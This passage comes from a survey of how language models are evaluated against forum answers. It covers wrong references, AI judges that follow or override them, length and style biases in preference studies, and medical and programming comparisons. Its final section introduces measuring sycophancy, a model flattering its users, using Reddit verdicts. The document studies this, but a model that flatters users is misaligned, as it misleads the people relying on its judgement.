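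Many forum evaluations grade answers more finely than right or wrong. In the Stack Overflow benchmark built by Alebachew and colleagues, an AI judge compares a model's answer with the accepted one and rates its correctness, completeness, faithfulness and conciseness from 1 to 10. If the ratings are fair wherever the reference is right, a similar formula gives the bias in the average rating. It is *e*, the share of questions with wrong references, times the average difference between the rating the model receives and the rating it deserves on those questions. For example, a correct answer that deserves a 9 for correctness but receives a 4 loses five points. If this happens on a tenth of the questions, the average falls by half a point.

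The most direct way to limit the bias is to reduce *e*. *RIMO* (2025), a benchmark of 335 olympiad problems, includes 99 contest problems with no official answer. It accepts a community answer to one of these only if the answer matches exactly in at least two of three sources: the Art of Problem Solving wiki, solutions explained on YouTube and a set of transcripts. If each source were wrong on 10 percent of problems and their errors were independent, two or more would be wrong on only 2.8 percent of problems, and a wrong answer would be accepted only if two of them gave the same one.

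The sources may not be independent, since someone making a video may have read the wiki first. The errors they share are likely to be tempting ones, which a model may repeat more often than a random mistake. Requiring sources to agree could therefore lower *e* but raise *c* on the wrong references that remain. But if only 2.8 percent of the references are wrong, no model's score can be off by more than 2.8 points.

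## How automatic graders behave when the reference is wrong

The bias formula doesn't account for the grader's own mistakes. Some graders reject correct answers because of their wording, and some AI judges overrule the reference, so the effect of a wrong reference depends on both the grader and the model.

### Word-overlap scores

ROUGE-L, a common version of ROUGE, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the reference, even if other words come in between. The score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of the answer and the share of the reference that this series covers.

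Krishna, Roy and Iyyer built a system that topped the public ELI5 ranking, then showed in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) that its ROUGE-L score of 24.4 meant little. Repeating the question five times scored 20.0, higher than two real systems of the time, which scored 16.1 and 18.5. A random answer to a different question scored 16.2.

The Reddit replies also scored poorly. Krishna and colleagues scored the longest reply to each question against the other replies, and the average was 21.2, lower than their own system's score. Yet volunteers who compared the two preferred the Reddit reply 68 percent of the time and the system's answer 14 percent. This happened even though each question had about 12 references and the score counted only the closest match. A question such as "What causes traffic?" has many good answers, and Reddit users can read the earlier replies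 and choose to say something different.

A factual error in the reference barely affects a measure as crude as word overlap. If a 100-word reference gives the wrong year, a model that gives the right one loses credit for only one word. When the reference is correct, giving the right year also earns credit for only one word.

Krishna and colleagues also found that 81 percent of a sample of ELI5 validation questions had a paraphrase in the training data, although Fan and colleagues had tried to prevent such overlap. The overlap makes correlated errors more likely.

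### Two ways an AI judge can go wrong

An AI judge can compare meanings rather than words, so a factual error in the reference matters much more. For example, one question in MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations, asks for the area of a triangle. The correct answer is 3, but the reference, which GPT-4 wrote, gives 0, so a judge that followed it would fail every model that got the question right. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) checked 40 of the benchmark's maths and reasoning references and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent.

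A judge that ignores the reference relies on what it learned in training, which may also be wrong. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference answer was about the actress in the 2003 film. The model being graded answered about the characters instead, and the judge marked its answer correct despite the reference. The researchers found the answer hard to fault, but the score no longer measured agreement with the reference.

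### Thirteen judges and deliberately wrong references

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely AI judges follow a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. It used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, one of them SciQ (school science), plus 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. None of the questions came from a forum.

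Each question was given a wrong reference in two ways. A random swap took an answer of the same type from another question, so the reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* became the actor Bing Russell. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer from GPT-5, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what Iceland is made of. Plausible swaps were kept only if none of the thirteen judges marked them correct.

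Lee and colleagues then wrote two full-sentence answers to each question, one matching the original reference and one matching the wrong one. Each judge graded both answers against both references. The researchers defined accuracy as adherence to the supplied reference, so a judge given the wrong reference counted as accurate if it marked the true answer incorrect and the false one correct.

On SciQ with random swaps, the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6 to 95.3. The breakdown by answer shows that similar drops can hide very different behaviour:

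| Judge (SciQ, random swaps) | Adherence to the wrong reference | True answers passed | False answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 8.2% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.8% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 58.3% | 76.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 35.1% | 76.9% | 47.1% |

GPT-4o failed nearly every answer. It seems to have passed an answer only when both the reference and its own knowledge supported it. The small Qwen reasoning model passed most answers supported by either the reference or its own knowledge. Only GPT-5 consistently followed the instructions.

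Several further tests suggest that the judges' own knowledge caused the drops. The drop almost disappeared when the wrong reference matched an answer the judge had given. Drops were larger when the swapped-in name belonged to a famous person and smaller on questions about fast-changing facts. Larger models did not follow the reference more closely than smaller ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that even strong judges often disregard the reference, but GPT-5 was an exception, losing at most 2.8 points on any dataset.

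### When the wrong reference is an accident

Following the reference helps when the judge is mistaken and the reference is right, for instance because a fact changed after the judge's training, but it is a fault when the reference is a wrong forum answer, such as a mistaken reply about a medicine. If the experiment's original references were true, a judge's factual accuracy when given a wrong reference is 100 percent minus its adherence. On the SciQ random swaps, that accuracy is 4.7 percent for GPT-5 and 64.9 percent for Qwen-2.5-72B.

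Forum mistakes are usually believable, so the plausible swaps represent them better than the Bing Russell swap does. With plausible swaps, GPT-4o rejected 93.7 to 99.5 percent of true answers, depending on the dataset, and GPT-5 rejected 96.4 to 99.3 percent. Some older judges rejected fewer. On SciQ, Qwen-2.5-72B still accepted 59 percent of the true answers, but it also accepted 97 percent of the false ones.

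In the earlier example, models X and Y have true accuracies of 92 and 80 percent, and 20 percent of the references are wrong. Suppose the judge makes no mistakes when the reference is right, and has the pass rates measured on the plausible SciQ swaps when it is wrong. With GPT-5's pass rates, X would score about 78 percent and Y about 90. With Qwen-2.5-72B's, X would score about 87 and Y about 92. Qwen follows wrong references less often, so X gets more of the credit it deserves, but Y still comes first because Qwen also passes errors that Y shares with the forum.

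A common misconception may appear in the forum reply, the model's answer and the judge's training data, leaving no conflict for the judge to detect. The experiment leaves out this case, the hardest for a forum evaluation, because Lee and colleagues removed any plausible swap that a judge accepted as true. The experiment also used single names, numbers and short terms, while a forum reply may contain ten claims, one of them wrong.

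### Anchoring in physics marking

Longer answers give a judge more chance to check the reasoning for itself. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark 1,151 of GPT-3.5's answers to school and textbook physics questions. Three people had already marked these answers. The models marked each answer without a solution, with the correct one, and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the five markers, made the false solutions by corrupting the correct ones, for example by flipping a sign or introducing a factor-of-ten error.

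The five models' mean mark differed from the human mark by an average of 12.7 percent of the available marks when the models were given no solution, 8.3 percent when given the correct one and 31.6 percent when given a false one. This is anchoring, a pull towards whatever material the judge is given. Human markers gave full marks to five answers to multi-mark questions, but all five models gave those answers zero when given a false solution.

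The models deferred only partly to the false solutions. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, they withheld between about 29 and 60 percent of the marks. The prompt told them to credit a correct alternative method, which may have limited their deference, though it also told them to be strict.

These figures give a rough idea of when a reference does more harm than good. If a share *e* of the solutions is false, the expected marking error with solutions is

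8.3 × (1 − *e*) + 31.6 × *e*,

which passes the 12.7 percent error of marking without solutions when *e* is about 0.19. The same calculation gives about 4 percent for Grok 4.1 and 30 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Most estimates of wrong advice on health forums, from 6 to 24 percent, fall in this range. The break-even point would be different for questions the judge knows less about, and forum errors may mislead a judge more or less than a flipped sign does.

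False solutions did less harm to the ranking of the answers. The correlation between the models' combined ranking and the human ranking was 0.85 with no solution and 0.77 with false ones. But every solution in that condition was false, whereas only some references in a forum test are wrong. Correct answers to the questions with wrong references lose marks, while equally good answers to other questions do not.

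Yeadon and colleagues also found that anchoring can make a judge look better than it is. When the models marked physics essays, the average error of their combined mark was 13.4 marks out of 100. After they saw sample essays with human marks, the error fell to 3.2, but their ranking of the essays still had almost no relation to the human ranking. The models had apparently learned what marks people usually give. The human markers barely agreed on the ranking either, so there may have been little consistent judgement for the models to reproduce.

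### References that are right but incomplete

Judges also mark correct answers wrong when the reference is accurate but incomplete. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people check 624 short answers to general-knowledge questions. An AI judge given only the references had rejected 66 correct answers and accepted 5 wrong ones. Most of the wrongful rejections came from incomplete references, even though the judge had every accepted answer on the dataset's list.

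These included 26 answers that the dataset labeled wrong but the annotators found factually correct. On average, judges given only the references scored them between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1, while judges also given retrieved facts scored them between 0.65 and 0.78. In a later sample, Feng and colleagues estimated that about 30 percent of the answers the dataset labeled wrong were factually correct, while only about 4 percent of those it labeled right were factually incorrect.

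*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports the same imbalance for legal questions. Its judge wrongly failed 10.8 percent of all the answers checked and wrongly passed 0.9 percent. It sometimes rejected correct answers that were less specific than the official one. Forum replies used as references could cause more of these errors, because the people who write them aren't trying to list every acceptable answer.

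Correct references can also make judges too literal. In the physics study, all five models wrongly gave full marks to 13 worthless answers when the models had no solution to compare against, but to only 2 when they had the correct one. However, the number of fully correct answers that all five failed rose from 9 to 12. For a question about how much longer one sports field was than another, the solution was 9.4 yards, and the models rejected 9.361.

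On open-ended tasks, even a good reference can mislead a judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested judges on finding errors in news summaries. Seeing the original article made their complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82 percent of that gain. A reference did help on questions with a single answer. Many forum questions have several good answers, so a judge may treat a harmless difference from the top-voted reply as a mistake.

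### Judges that write their own reference

Grading without a reference avoids relying on a bad forum answer, but judges then tend to give wrong answers too much credit. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found this in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85 percent of verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human judgements.

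Another option is for the judge to answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried this with 11 models on 21 tasks in *Do Before You Judge*. With this method, how well a model judged was much more closely linked to how well it answered the questions itself. On MMLU Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the method improved on ordinary judging only for models that answered more than about half the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues warn that a judge whose own answer is wrong may penalise a correct one.

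Krumdick and colleagues measured this weakness by comparing judges' verdicts with human ones on maths, reasoning and finance questions, using an agreement score where 1 is perfect. On questions GPT-4o could not answer, its agreement with humans was 0.21 with no reference, 0.24 with its own answer as the reference and 0.67 with a correct human-written one. Self-written references therefore help least on questions the judge cannot answer.

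For a forum evaluation, this method replaces the forum's errors with the judge's. That is an improvement if the judge is right more often than the top-voted reply, which is likely for textbook facts but less so for a bug that only a few users have hit in a recent software release. The method also creates a new kind of correlated error, in which a judge that learned from data similar to the model's may pass a false answer because it would have given the same one.

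### What can be done at the grading step

Adding references mainly helps when the original reference is incomplete. Most ELI5 threads have a second reply that cleared the score threshold, and a judge that accepted either reply would fail fewer correct answers. But each extra reply is another chance to accept a mistake. If one reply in five is wrong and the errors are independent, 49 percent of questions with three references will have at least one wrong reference. Requiring an answer to agree with a majority of the replies reduces this risk, but makes the judge strict again towards unusual correct answers.

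Giving the grader retrieved evidence has better experimental support. Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm that first searches Wikipedia using only the question, so the answer being graded cannot influence the results. A language model then condenses the results into a short note. FactForm normally passes an answer that matches a reference, and it checks the note before failing one that doesn't.

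FactForm was tested on 998 new answers, 400 of which were labeled by people. It withheld 8.2 percent of the credit that correct answers deserved, compared with 16.1 to 19.8 percent for three AI judges that saw only the references. It was about as lenient towards wrong answers as the most lenient of these judges. It cost about $0.0034 per answer instead of $0.0008. On answers the dataset had marked correct, the simplest reference-based judge was more accurate than FactForm.

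FactForm accepts answers that match the reference without checking them against the note. This is a weakness for forum data because it also accepts answers that repeat a wrong reference. The harm is small if only 4 percent of matching answers are wrong, but could be large if the references are top-voted health replies. A forum version should also check matching answers against the evidence.

Graders also need good evidence. For 212 of the 998 questions, the Wikipedia passages did not settle the answer. Wikipedia will rarely cover a particular patient's symptoms or a bug in a small software library. In the summary experiment, giving the judge a plausible but wrong document instead of the right article raised its false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

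A third remedy is to let the judge dispute the reference. The closest evidence comes from the prompts Lee and colleagues tried on GPT-4o. The model followed the reference more closely when told to rely only on it. When told to reason before its verdict, it followed the random SciQ swaps less closely and must have accepted at least 32 percent of the true answers, compared with 14.5 percent before. But reasoning made it follow plausible swaps more closely. Letting a judge dispute the reference may therefore help it catch absurd references but not believable ones.

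A judge that can object to a reference should record the objection separately rather than silently change the grade. Otherwise, readers can't tell how much of a score depends on the references and how much on the judge's own knowledge. Researchers should also keep the disputed questions. When Feng and colleagues let earlier graders answer "cannot judge", 79 to 89 percent of the answers given this verdict were correct, so leaving them out would have lowered the models' scores.

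Experts can settle these conflicts at modest cost. The lexicographers who corrected the word-meaning test reviewed only the 363 items where models and labels disagreed. At the $3.25 per question that Xu and colleagues paid, one expert opinion on each of those items would cost about $1,200.

Reviewing only conflicts misses any error that the forum, the model and the judge all share. Reviewing a random sample of the other answers as well can reveal such errors, and the labelling of the 998 answers shows how to do this. People checked all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with at least one other AI judge, plus 233 chosen at random from the remaining 831. Feng and colleagues then weighted those 233 to represent all 831. In a forum evaluation, the experts would need to check the references in the random sample too, and their verdicts could also serve as the audited subset for a statistical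 correction.

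## Comparing models with people through forum posts

A forum reply can serve as the human baseline for a model when raters choose the better of two answers. A result such as "preferred 79 percent of the time" then depends not only on accuracy but also on who wrote the human answers, how much effort they made and what the raters valued.

### What a preference percentage measures

Suppose raters always choose the correct answer when only one is correct. When both are correct or both are wrong, they choose the one whose style they like better. Let *m* be the share of the model's answers that are correct, *h* the share of the human answers that are correct, and *p* how often raters favour the model's style. If the model and the people make their errors independently, the model wins this share of the comparisons:

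*m*(1 − *h*) + *p*[*mh* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *h*)].

If the model is right 80 percent of the time and people are right 90 percent of the time, the model can still win 67 percent of the comparisons despite making twice as many errors. This happens if raters always choose the correct answer when only one is correct, and otherwise favour the model's style 80 percent of the time. Real raters miss some errors, so style decides even more of the comparisons. When both the model and people are nearly always right, the win percentage reflects style almost entirely.

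### One model against two groups of people

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared the same model with two groups of people and got noticeably different results. The model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to search the web, save quotations from the pages it found and write an answer citing them. For each question, the best version produced 64 answers and submitted the one that a reward model predicted people would like most.

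In one comparison, contractors answered ELI5 questions using the same text-based browser as the model. Both the contractors and the model cited their sources, and raters followed detailed instructions about relevance, coherence and trustworthy references. The raters preferred the model's answer 56 percent of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

The other group was the Reddit users who wrote the top-voted answers. Reddit answers seldom cite sources, so Nakano and colleagues removed the model's citations. They also hired new raters who had not seen the detailed instructions and gave them much shorter ones. Raters preferred the model's answer in 69 percent of these comparisons.

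Nakano and colleagues consider the 56 percent figure more meaningful, for four reasons:

1. Raters struggle to judge whether an answer is true without references, because even with a search engine they often need expertise. The contractors supplied references, while Reddit users mostly did not.
2. When raters have minimal instructions, it is harder to know what criteria they are using.
3. The model's style still differed from Reddit's after the researchers removed its citations, so raters could have guessed which answer was which. Some Reddit answers also contained links, and the raters had instructions not to follow them.
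4. People visit r/explainlikeimfive for original, simplified explanations, which the researchers did not want raters to reward. Many questions there also attract only a few low-effort replies, whereas researchers can tell contractors what to aim for and how hard to try.

The writers, raters, instructions and citations all changed at once, so the 13-point gap does not measure how much worse the Reddit answers were.

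The comparison with contractors was also biased. The reward model was trained on comparisons people made under the same procedure, so it picked the best of 64 answers by nearly the same standard that the raters then applied. The contractors' answers were not selected this way.

Neither percentage measures how often the model was right. Nakano and colleagues also tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75 percent of the time, and both true and informative 54 percent of the time. People did better on this test, although raters had preferred the model's answers to those of paid writers on ELI5 questions, which are very different.

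### ChatGPT and the physicians of r/AskDocs

Ayers and colleagues compared a model with better-qualified people and reported a larger advantage for the model. They randomly drew 195 questions that a verified physician had answered on r/AskDocs in October 2022. Two months later, they gave the questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals judged each pair of replies and preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6 percent of the 585 evaluations. By their average ratings, 78.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies were good or very good, compared with 22.1 percent of the physicians'.

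Nobody checked the replies against a factual standard, and the raters considered accuracy only as one part of overall quality. Ayers and colleagues averaged the raters' scores, which they describe as suited to subjective judgements without a ground truth, such as those in figure skating.

In one example from the paper, all three raters preferred ChatGPT's reply to a physician's, even though they gave the physician's a higher average score for quality (4.67 against 4.33 out of 5). Someone had hit their head on a metal bar and asked whether to see a doctor, and the physician listed the symptoms that would call for a trip to the emergency room. ChatGPT's reply scored higher for empathy (4.67 against 2.33).

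Five of the paper's authors rated the replies. They did not know who had written each one, but they presumably knew what the study was testing, and they acknowledge in the paper that this could have biased them. The physicians were volunteers answering strangers on a public forum, without the medical records or the relationship they might have had with their own patients.

The physicians also wrote much less, averaging 52 words per reply compared with ChatGPT's 211. To see whether length explained the result, Ayers and colleagues looked separately at the longer physician replies. The raters' preference for ChatGPT fell to 71.4 percent when the physician's reply was longer than the median and to 62.0 percent when it was in the longest quarter.

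This analysis did not make the lengths equal. The longest quarter of physician replies included some as short as 62 words, while three-quarters of ChatGPT's replies had at least 168. The fall could also have occurred because physicians who write more know the subject better or take more trouble. A better test would be to ask ChatGPT for 50-word replies or pay physicians to write 200 words.

### What critics said about the study

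When the paper came out in April 2023, eight academics commented on it in the British Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*. Mirella Lapata of the University of Edinburgh said that unless the study controlled for length, nobody could know whether the raters had judged style or content. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London called the question "Which response is better?" rather vague. She added that physicians who were not native English speakers might have lost marks for fluency.

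James Davenport of the University of Bath thought that length and style must have made it obvious which reply was ChatGPT's. He also questioned all three raters' preference for ChatGPT's reply to a person who had swallowed a toothpick. The physician wrote that the toothpick had probably passed into the intestines, while ChatGPT wrote that, without symptoms, it was "safe to assume" that the toothpick had passed through the digestive system. Davenport considered the physician's statement more accurate.

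Nello Cristianini, also at Bath, was more favourable. He thought the study compared ChatGPT and doctors fairly under the same conditions, though he noted that exchanging text is natural only for ChatGPT. He and one other commentator said the raters had assessed accuracy, but the raters had judged quality, which readers can easily mistake for a fact check.

In a letter to the journal, *Machine-Made Empathy?*, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) argued that the physicians had written in the style of a social network while ChatGPT had used its standard conversational tone. They suggested telling ChatGPT to reply like a Reddit user, which might have made the results more comparable. Ayers, Dredze and Smith (2023) replied in the journal's November issue. The original paper had already conceded that raters might have mistaken length for empathy, that no patients had judged the replies, and that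 the forum's questions might differ from those patients normally send to their doctors.

### How much length and style can matter

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) measured what raters reward. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited them where necessary. The versions differed in length, factual errors and quality of English. One answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to cope with stress.

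Raters chose between two versions at a time, and Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Each version started at about 1,000 and gained points when raters chose it.

| Version | Crowd workers | Expert raters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
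| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

Among crowd workers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score by 121 points, while adding several major errors lowered the score by only 66. Their ratings imply that a long answer with major errors would beat a short correct one about 58 percent of the time. The expert raters' scores imply that the short correct answer would win about 69 percent of the time.

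These experts had a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country but did not specialize in the questions' subjects, and they judged only 200 pairs. Some preference for longer answers is also reasonable, because they can contain more useful detail. Still, the experiment shows that a fourfold difference in length, as in the r/AskDocs study, could strongly affect preferences.

Xu and colleagues asked people with degrees in the relevant subjects to compare GPT-3's answers with highly upvoted Reddit replies. They report that these evaluators preferred the model's answers 61.8 percent of the time, but this figure is an average that gives each of seven fields equal weight. If every judgement is weighted equally instead, the evaluators preferred the model's answers in 78 of 145 comparisons, or 54 percent, which is too close to half to show a clear preference.

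The results varied greatly by field. The specialists preferred the model's answer in 27 of 30 comparisons about economics and law, but in only 11 of 45 about history. The human replies about history were the longest, averaging 356 words, so the model did worst where forum members had apparently made the most effort. The history questions were also the longest and most complex, which may have made them harder for the model.

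Xu and colleagues also compared 50 of the specialists' explanations with 50 written by WebGPT's raters. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and WebGPT's raters in 20. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the specialists' explanations and 6 of the raters'. WebGPT's raters were more likely than the specialists to favour short, direct answers, unlike the crowd workers in Wu and Aji's experiment. Because different raters may reward or penalise length, researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the longer answer's score.

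### Polishing the human answer

If people's answers lose mainly because of presentation, editing them should close the gap. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with newer models and 210 participants, using posts from r/getdisciplined, a subreddit where people ask for help with self-discipline.

In the first of two experiments, 161 raters judged replies to 50 posts. For each post, they saw the top-voted comment, another highly ranked comment, and replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters worked in fields such as teaching, counselling and human resources. The paper calls them experts but notes that they "may not technically be".

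Both models ranked clearly above both comments, and the gap widened when raters imagined the person following the advice for several months. GPT-4o scored slightly better than the newer GPT-5 on most measures. Raters judged the models' replies to be AI-generated far more often than the human comments, but still preferred the models' replies. Because the models might have seen the threads in training, Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on 20 posts from November 2025, with three team members as raters. GPT-4o again beat the top-voted comment.

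In the second experiment, a language model revised the top-voted comments and GPT-4o's replies for 25 of the posts. It revised each text twice, once by identifying and filling the gaps itself and once by following suggestions from the earlier raters. Another 49 raters then compared the four revisions.

The best-ranked answers overall were human comments that the model had revised on its own. For long-term benefit, GPT-4o's replies revised in the same way ranked first. These results suggest that a good forum answer needs only some polishing to compete with an AI answer.

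However, the editing changed much more than the style. Although instructed to make minimal changes, the model lengthened the human comments from an average of 113 words to 317 and added advice. The human comments revised according to raters' suggestions averaged only 120 words and ranked last on both questions. The experiment therefore can't show whether the longer version won because of its style, its length or the added advice.

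Preferences are more informative here than in medicine, because a question about self-discipline has no single correct answer that raters might overlook. But Kumar and colleagues did not test whether the advice worked or assess its safety.

### Counting errors in programming answers

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) gave 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5, and found incorrect information in 52 percent of its answers.

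Two of the researchers labelled the answers sentence by sentence. They looked for factual errors, misunderstood concepts, faulty code and wrong terminology, and counted an answer as incorrect if it had even one error. They compared each answer with the accepted one and consulted official documentation, tutorials and blog posts. After several practice rounds, their agreement on 20 new answers reached 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They then divided the remaining answers between them, so only one person labelled most of the answers.

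Kabir and colleagues recorded differences from the accepted answer separately from errors, and found such differences in 78 percent of ChatGPT's answers. Only 52 percent contained an error, so at least 26 percent must have been correct but different from the accepted answer. This can happen when, for example, a debugging question has several working solutions.

But the researchers did not search the accepted answers for errors in the same way, so the 52 percent figure has no human equivalent to compare it with. Given what other studies have found about insecure and obsolete code, a sentence-by-sentence search would probably have found errors in many accepted answers too. If the researchers trusted an accepted answer that was wrong, they could also have marked a correct ChatGPT answer as wrong.

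The error rate varied with the popularity and age of the questions. It was 45 percent for the most viewed questions and 58 percent for the least viewed. It was also higher for questions posted after ChatGPT's release (58 percent) than for older ones (47 percent). The sample contained roughly equal numbers from each group, so a more typical mix of questions could have given a different overall rate.

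In a smaller experiment, twelve programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones and could run the code to test it. They preferred the human answer 65 percent of the time, but failed to recognise incorrect answers 39 percent of the time. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong in 77 percent of cases. Even choosing at random would have produced a figure of about 63 percent, because the researchers had chosen eight questions and ChatGPT had answered five of them incorrectly.

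Kabir and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a sample of 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered six correctly. This result does not give an overall error rate for GPT-4, because the sample excluded questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. Both models are now several generations old, so the 52 percent figure should not be used to describe current ones.

### Specialists score a kidney disease forum

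In *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) selected 60 popular questions from KidneyCafe, South Korea's largest online kidney disease community. They collected answers from the forum and four models in October 2024 and applied the same accuracy scale to all of them.

Fifteen specialists rated the answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy and safety. Five nephrologists rated answers to questions about tests and symptoms, five pharmacists rated those about medicines and supplements, and five dietitians rated those about food. The forum's answers averaged 2.49 for accuracy, while the models' averages ranged from 3.08 for Naver's CLOVA X to 3.60 for GPT-4o. For safety, the forum's answers averaged 2.44 and GPT-4o's averaged 3.67.

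These ratings are stronger evidence than a preference percentage that the answers differ in accuracy, but they mix correctness with completeness. To earn 5 for accuracy, an answer had to be completely accurate and a "comprehensive explanation", so a correct one-line forum reply could lose marks. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the answers for length, context or style. The specialists did not know which model had written each answer, but they could probably recognise a forum post.

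An average of 2.49 also doesn't show how many forum answers were wrong, because a set of mediocre answers could produce the same average as a mix of excellent and dangerous ones. Still, specialists in the study found the forum answers less accurate and less safe than answers from ordinary chatbots of two years ago. The gap may be larger with today's models.

### Asking clinicians to answer

Researchers can avoid some problems with volunteer replies by recruiting clinicians. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues (2025) asked three radiation oncologists with at least ten years' experience to answer 50 questions from other doctors' everyday work. The oncologists could consult the literature but could not use generative AI. The study compared their answers with those of OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model that hospitals can run on their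 own computers.

Doctors rated the answers to the questions they had submitted, without being told who wrote each answer. The clinicians' answers averaged 3.63 out of 5 for quality, and the model's averaged 3.38. The doctors considered 13 percent of the clinicians' answers potentially harmful, compared with 16 percent of the model's. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only 50 questions the study could easily have missed a real one.

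The result also depended on which clinician served as the baseline. The doctors marked 8 of the model's 50 answers as potentially harmful, compared with 4, 7 and 8 of the 50 answers written by each of the three clinicians. The model's rate was twice the safest clinician's and the same as the least safe clinician's. Judging potential harm is a matter of opinion, so some of this variation may come from the raters.

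The recruited experts' answers still differed from the model's in length and style. The clinicians answered as if a colleague had asked them the question, and their answers had a median length of 17 words. The model's had a median of 36, even though the model was told to answer very briefly. The raters correctly identified the source of 78 percent of the clinicians' answers and 72 percent of the model's. Dennstädt and colleagues suggest that recognizing the source may have unconsciously biased the quality ratings.

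In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy and preference separately. They collected 200 questions about weight-loss surgery, a fifth from patient support groups and the rest from consultations. Two specialists and GPT-4o answered them, and another specialist checked the answers without knowing who had written each one.

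The reviewer corrected 13 of GPT-4o's answers (6.5 percent) and 9 of the specialists' (4.5 percent). One of GPT-4o's answers was potentially dangerous because it left out critical information. The difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance, and a study would need about 2,000 questions to have a good chance of detecting it.

Patients had much stronger preferences. Of the 189 patients, 64.9 percent preferred GPT-4o's answers, 18.5 percent preferred the specialists' and the rest rated them equally. Differences in correctness can't explain most of this gap, because neither answer needed correction for at least 178 of the 200 questions.

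Length and completeness probably explain more of it. GPT-4o's answers were more than twice as long as the specialists', which patients found too short. Patients gave GPT-4o 4.5 out of 5 for completeness and the specialists 3.4, although the reviewer considered the two similarly complete. The specialists spent 219 minutes on all 200 questions, or about 66 seconds each, so recruited experts won't necessarily put more effort into an answer than a volunteer on a forum.

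### What each design can show

| Design | Example | What a good result for the model shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lay raters choose between the model and a top-voted reply | Nakano and colleagues, Reddit comparison | Readers like its answers better than those on the forum |
| Raters choose between the model and people given the same task | Nakano and colleagues, contractor comparison | It meets the raters' criteria at least as well as those people |
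| Professionals choose between the model and a forum reply | Ayers and colleagues; Xu and colleagues | Informed readers prefer its answers, possibly for reasons other than accuracy |
| Reviewers search only the model's answers for errors | Kabir and colleagues | It makes few errors, though people might make fewer |
| Specialists rate the accuracy of both | Hwang and colleagues | It gives better information than the forum, if length and completeness don't explain the scores |
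| A specialist corrects both, and patients state a preference | Vedder and colleagues | It can be as accurate as the clinicians recruited, whether or not patients prefer it |

To show that a model is more accurate than a forum, specialists would need to check both sets of answers for the same errors. They should also report the questions that only one side got right, since questions that both got right or both got wrong don't help show which is more accurate. The answers must also be chosen fairly. Comparing a model's best answer out of 64 with a physician's first reply favors the model, while comparing the model's first answer with the best of 30 forum replies favors people.

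Some questions about a model can be answered without comparing it with people. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model trained to quote evidence for its answers. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. On a selection of ELI5 questions, 67 percent of answers passed both tests. When the model declined to answer the third of questions on which it was least confident, the pass rate rose to 80 percent.

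The 67 percent figure is close to WebGPT's 69 percent against Reddit, but it measures how many answers met a fixed standard, not how often the model won, so a low-effort Reddit reply can't raise it. However, Menick and colleagues warn that an answer supported by evidence may still be false. If the model quotes a web page that repeats a common misconception, a rater who trusts the page will approve the wrong answer.

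## Safety evaluations that rely on forum answers or verdicts

Researchers also use forum data to measure harm. Some use verdicts from r/AmItheAsshole to test whether a model flatters its users, and others use forum replies to judge whether its advice is safe. The direction of errors in the forum data matters as well as their frequency, because some errors make a careful model look harmful and others make dangerous answers look safe.

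### Measuring sycophancy against the crowd

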